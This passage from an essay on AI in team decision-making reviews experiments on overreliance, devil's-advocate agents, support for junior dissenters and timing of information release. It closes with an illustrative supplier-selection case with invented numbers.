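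Discussion is also more useful when conditions change unexpectedly, because the AI is then more likely to be wrong. If a flood has closed half the roads and the AI's error rate rises from 5% to 30%, the team should discuss any decision where a mistake would cost more than $500, instead of $3,000. But someone has to notice the change and tell the rest of the team.

A team that has let an AI handle the routine work for a year may also be out of practice at catching the AI's mistakes. If discussion now catches just 10% of them, it pays off only above $2,000, even after the flood. The team would then be right to skip many discussions that would have been worthwhile a year earlier.

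None of these experiments made a reliable AI start to fail partway through. The closest evidence is Thornton's cockpit study, in which crews chose worse routes with the autopilot on, but only in rough air. Even there, the autopilot was working properly.

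## Which division of work keeps both the information and the dissent?

The three views also differ on whether a team has to accept less challenge to get more information. If people stop questioning because the AI volunteers facts, the team has to choose between information and challenge. If they stop because of something else the AI does, such as recommending an option, the team could restrict that and still let the AI share facts freely.

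### Setting autonomy stage by stage

One proposal is to set the AI's autonomy separately for each stage of the work, giving it wide freedom to find and share facts but little or none to recommend, decide or act. The clinic team's AI could then post flood records whenever it found them, but couldn't name a preferred site until the members had made up their own minds.

The National Academies committee's review of research on automation supports this. The committee expects AI to be most useful when it helps people understand a situation. This use is also the least likely to leave them "out of the loop", knowing too little about what is happening to take over when the machine fails. Advice on decisions may also help if people can easily see the reasons for it, though it can bias their choice. The riskiest AI does a whole job, from gathering the data to acting on it. But this research measured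 how well people understood the situation and how hard they worked, not whether colleagues argued with each other.

Experiments on teams support giving an AI freedom to share facts on its own initiative, since it can help a team this way without deciding anything. Schumann and colleagues' baseball agent, designed to supply evidence without offering an opinion, improved fans' forecasts of winners without reducing how much they wrote. The facilitator that Córdova and colleagues tested also improved decisions. When it wrote to members privately, there was about half as much repetition of facts that everyone already had, after allowing for how much each group discussed.

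The other half of the proposal, that a team is better off if the AI doesn't recommend, remains untested. Both of these experiments compared groups with and without an AI. To test it, researchers would have to give two sets of teams an AI with the same facts and let the AI recommend an option in only one set. Wright's air-defence experiment varied automation by stage, but its computer took no part in the discussion.

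It is also hard to share facts without recommending something. The baseball agent's evidence about one pitcher moved a group slightly toward that pitcher's team. If the clinic team's AI posts four advantages of site B and one of site A, everyone can tell which site it favours. A ban on recommendations therefore needs a second rule requiring the AI to report on every option in the same way. Even that may not be enough, because Claude Code seems to have swayed the analysts who worked with it more through its choices of method than through its arguments for a conclusion.

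### Judging before the AI speaks

Asking team members to write down their own answer before they see the AI's gives them something to compare it with. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a design that interrupts automatic agreement and makes people think. Another version asks people to consider why the AI's suggestion might be wrong.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), such designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with just explaining the AI's recommendations, but people liked them less. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which summarises that research, notes that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. This matters because a team can stop using a tool it dislikes. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a researcher who expects doctors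 and lawyers to put up with more of this inconvenience than consumers would.

These designs also don't work for everyone, and they may do the least for people who most need a push to think. In the 2021 experiment, they helped most among people with a high "need for cognition", meaning people who enjoy effortful thinking. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs tested there failed to reduce the bias from AI advice, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

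In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) go further and never show people the AI's answer. One person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie.

The researchers tested this by recombining more than 41,000 existing judgements from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. In all ten, the method was more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. The table shows what happened when the AI disagreed with the first person.

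| | One person who then saw the AI's advice | Independent tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's answer when it was right | 34% | 71% |
| Rejected the AI's answer when it was wrong | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the advice usually kept their own answer, so their main mistake was ignoring good advice. The film viewers in the trivia experiments did the opposite, which shows how much reliance on AI varies with the task.

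The tiebreaker method did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. When the AI was wrong, the method was about 12 points less accurate than giving one person advice. Although it was designed to protect independent judgement, the method takes the decision away from the person who disagreed with the AI. When that person is right, they can't explain why to the tiebreaker, who may well repeat the AI's mistake. This would be a serious weakness in a hidden profile. The method also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

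The participants in this comparison did not talk to each other. A team could combine the two ideas by having members write down their answers privately before discussing them. Otherwise, the group may hear early preferences and settle on a favourite before it has weighed the alternatives.

A milder measure is to keep the AI silent until someone invites it, although Johnson and colleagues found that pairs often invited their talking agent early and then let it stay. The National Academies committee calls automation "adaptable" when people set its level themselves and "adaptive" when the system does. A review the committee cites found that adaptable automation generally led to better performance and a more manageable workload than adaptive automation, though few studies had compared the two. But people may be too busy to change the setting when they most need to.

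### An AI that argues

Tsuchiya and Baba found that people who see advice from several AIs conform less when one of the AIs dissents. A team could therefore ask an AI to play devil's advocate, arguing against a position to test it. A person in that role risks annoying colleagues and may not believe the argument.

Chiang, Lu and colleagues tested this in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024) with 350 people in 120 groups, nearly all with three members. Each group read eight profiles of criminal defendants and predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. Members first made a prediction alone, then saw one from an AI model called RiskComp, discussed the case by text and voted. The researchers had trained RiskComp on data that left out Black defendants with few earlier offences. In the experiment, it was right about only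 37.5% of such defendants, compared with 62.5% of the others.

In most groups, a second AI joined the discussion as devil's advocate. It argued against either RiskComp's prediction or the majority's initial view. It either asked three critical questions at the start and then stopped, or kept replying to what people wrote. These options combined to make four kinds of advocate.

Of the four kinds of advocate, only the one that kept arguing against RiskComp made groups significantly more accurate than groups without an advocate, and that result was barely significant (p = 0.047). If the four tests were independent, the chance of at least one reaching significance by luck would be nearly one in five. Accuracy also improved mainly on the defendants that RiskComp had been trained to handle. No advocate significantly reduced how often groups followed RiskComp when it was wrong, which was the problem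 the researchers most wanted to solve. They had earlier found that groups follow a wrong AI even more readily than individuals do.

An advocate that argued against the majority had no significant effect on accuracy. The researchers suggest that its arguments weren't convincing enough or that they discouraged people from talking. Some groups learned to ignore an advocate that repeated itself.

Unlike most experiments on AI in teams, this one varied how much initiative the AI had. Every AI advocate could speak without being asked, but half could do so only at the start, and none had authority over the decision. Groups with the more active advocates were no more accurate overall. They followed RiskComp's mistakes slightly less often, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.063). In groups where the advocate kept challenging RiskComp, however, people wrote about 198 more words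 than in groups with no advocate. This is evidence that an AI with more initiative doesn't necessarily quiet its teammates, although the word count includes what people wrote to the advocate and doesn't measure how often they objected.

Groups whose advocate kept attacking RiskComp didn't have to give up information to get challenge. They talked more and decided slightly better, but enjoyed working together less. They rated their teammates' information 3.8 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 4.4 in groups without an advocate. They also rated their own performance lowest of all the groups, although they made the most accurate decisions.

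### Helping a junior member dissent

Chiang and colleagues' participants were strangers of equal rank. In most organisations, someone with a doubt may have to disagree with the person who decides their pay. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recreated that situation with 96 people in South Korea in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*.

The researchers formed 24 groups of four and randomly assigned three members of each group to be seniors and one to be a junior. The chat labelled every message with the sender's rank. Seniors were responsible for the company's stability, which gave them a reason to prefer a safe option, while the junior had to impress people with a bold one. After the discussions, the seniors decided whether the junior should get a bonus, although everyone actually received the same pay.

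Each group made two decisions, promoting a team leader and choosing a contractor, with 20 minutes for each. It made one decision without AI and the other with an agent built on GPT-4o. In 12 groups, the agent questioned the majority's view after every eight messages. In the other 12, the agent did the same, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about this channel, so they couldn't tell the junior's arguments from the agent's.

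The table gives the juniors' average ratings out of 7 and the average amount they typed.

| | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI counterarguments plus private channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

The counterarguments made juniors feel more satisfied and less marginalised, but not significantly safer. The private channel was meant to protect juniors but made them feel less safe, less satisfied and less influential. Juniors with the private channel typed more, but the increase was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Seniors' ratings hardly changed.

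Interviews suggest why the private channel backfired. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." This didn't hurt juniors when the argument was the agent's own, but when a junior had supplied it, they saw their opinion dismissed and couldn't defend it without risking exposure. Juniors also had to follow two conversations and wait for the agent's next turn, by which time the discussion might have moved on. Some disliked how the agent reworded their ideas, and one wondered who would be responsible if the agent's argument changed the decision.

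About 80% of group decisions matched what the seniors wanted. This suggests that an AI can make a junior feel better about a discussion without giving them much more influence over the result. It doesn't show that the groups chose badly, because the tasks had no right answer. Lee and colleagues propose that every member should have to reply briefly to the AI's counterargument before the group votes, but they haven't tested this.

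The experiment compared groups with and without an AI, and compared two ways of supporting a dissenter. The AI had no power to decide in any group, so the experiment did not test different levels of autonomy. Only 12 juniors tried each version, so the averages are uncertain. The researchers counted messages and characters rather than objections, so they can't say whether juniors challenged their seniors more often.

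*Can You Say This for Me?* describes a different way for an AI to speak for someone. People in the same room wore headsets that showed a character called Bob at the table. A member who didn't want to raise a point aloud could privately choose a type of remark, such as a challenge, and pick one of three points the system suggested. After the member confirmed it, the system reworded the point to fit the conversation. Bob then raised a hand and said it during a pause, without revealing whose it was.

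Sixteen people tried both Bob and an anonymous text board. Eight reported using Bob to make a point they hadn't said aloud, and three reported using the text board that way. The researchers observed three occasions when Bob's remark led to an exchange among several people, and none when a post on the board did. In one case, a participant who had used Bob then spoke directly.

Bob may have worked better than the private channel because everyone had the same tool. Users could guess that a person was behind a remark, so they had a reason to answer it, whereas the seniors in Lee and colleagues' study thought they were ignoring a machine. But Bob's users were not juniors whose bonus depended on the others, and 16 people are too few to settle the question. Participants also complained about timing, ownership and whether they could trust the rewording. Because the system suggests points to raise,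 it may influence what people object to as well as how they say it.

### Releasing facts after people report

An AI that is free to share facts will usually share them early. *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (Sinchaisri and Wang, 2026) shows mathematically that early sharing can make people less honest. In its model, two managers each know whether local conditions call for more or less activity. An AI knows the forecast for the whole project, which determines how large the change should be. Each manager has a private preference for a stronger or weaker response than the company wants, and each wants the other's action to be close to their own.

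Suppose, as a simplified example, that a manager's local conditions justify an increase. The project forecast is equally likely to justify a change of 1 unit or 5, and the manager wants 2 units less than the company does. If the AI first announces that the right change is 1, the manager wants 1 − 2 = −1, a cut. The manager then has a reason to report falling demand so that the colleague cuts as well.

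If the AI waits, the manager expects the forecast to be 3 on average, and so expects to want 3 − 2 = 1, an increase. An honest report then serves the manager's interests better than a false one. Once both managers have reported, the AI can release the forecast for them to use when they act.

Sinchaisri and Wang prove that releasing information later can sustain honest factual reports where releasing it early would prevent them, but they haven't tested this on people. Real employees may not calculate this way, and most have other reasons to be honest. Waiting also keeps colleagues from discussing a forecast until they see it. When both managers' preferences point in the same direction as the company's, disclosing everything at the start captures most of the available benefit. A team should probably hold back a fact only when someone has a clear reason to adjust their report to it.

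### Choosing a supplier

The following case is an illustration with invented numbers. A company that makes hospital beds must choose among three suppliers of electric motors. The team is a buyer, an engineer, a warehouse manager and an accountant. Its AI can read the bids, the company's delivery records and the team chat. The accountant is the most senior and prefers the cheapest supplier. The engineer remembers that this supplier's motors overheated in a trial, but no file mentions the overheating.

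The team sets the AI's freedom separately at each stage:

| Stage | What the AI may do by itself | What the people do |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Search the files and, once everyone has recorded a first view, post facts with sources about all three suppliers | Privately rank the suppliers and list facts that the others may not know |
| Analysing it | Point out figures that conflict, and ask for facts that are missing | Share what they know and discuss what it means for the beds |
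| Choosing | Ask one question about the leading supplier's weaknesses, but recommend a supplier only if asked after a private vote | Each answer the question, then vote |
| Carrying it out | Draft the contract | Two members approve it before the buyer sends it |

The AI has a lot of initiative in the first two stages but no decision authority at any stage. It gives sources so people can check its facts quickly. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task oneself.

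When the AI asks whether anyone has seen these motors fail, the engineer can mention the trial in reply without seeming to attack the accountant's choice, but the engineer still has to speak up. The arrangement takes each member about ten minutes of preparation, or 40 minutes in total, which is reasonable for a three-year contract but too long for buying a box of screws.

The team can check whether the arrangement works by comparing the private lists with the chat. Suppose the members listed 12 private facts, mentioned nine of them in the chat, and made four challenges, three to each other and one to the AI. Counts from one purchase mean little, because an easy choice warrants few objections. The team could track 20 purchases and toss a coin before each to decide whether the AI also recommends a supplier at the start. If people still mention about nine facts per purchase but make only one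 challenge when the AI recommends early, the early recommendation is probably reducing dissent without adding information. No published experiment has made this comparison.

To test whether people challenge the right things, and not just how often they challenge, a colleague outside the team could plant errors in the AI's material, such as a delivery time of four weeks instead of 14, and reveal them before anyone signs a contract. Some errors should be omissions, like a missing product recall, because training did not help Skitka's crews notice omissions. An error counts as caught only if someone tells the team and the team corrects it.

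Suppose the colleague plants two errors in each of ten purchases and the team catches 14 of the 20. That is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%, so one drill gives only a rough estimate of the team's true rate. Even that interval assumes that catching one error doesn't affect the chance of catching the next. In practice, people who have found one planted error will probably look harder for others, so the drill will make the team seem more careful than it usually is.

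Comparing two arrangements takes even more planted errors. If the team catches 14 of 20 when the AI only shares facts and 10 of 20 when it also recommends, chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about one time in five. To detect a real difference between 70% and 50% with 80% power, the company would need about 90 planted errors under each arrangement. A large purchasing department could plant that many over a year or two, but a team that chooses a few suppliers a year could not.

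A small team can learn more by comparing the errors it missed with the doubts its members kept to themselves. Members could note these doubts privately after each vote. If someone had doubted four of six missed errors, the team noticed most of those errors but didn't discuss them, and an AI that posts more facts won't fix that.
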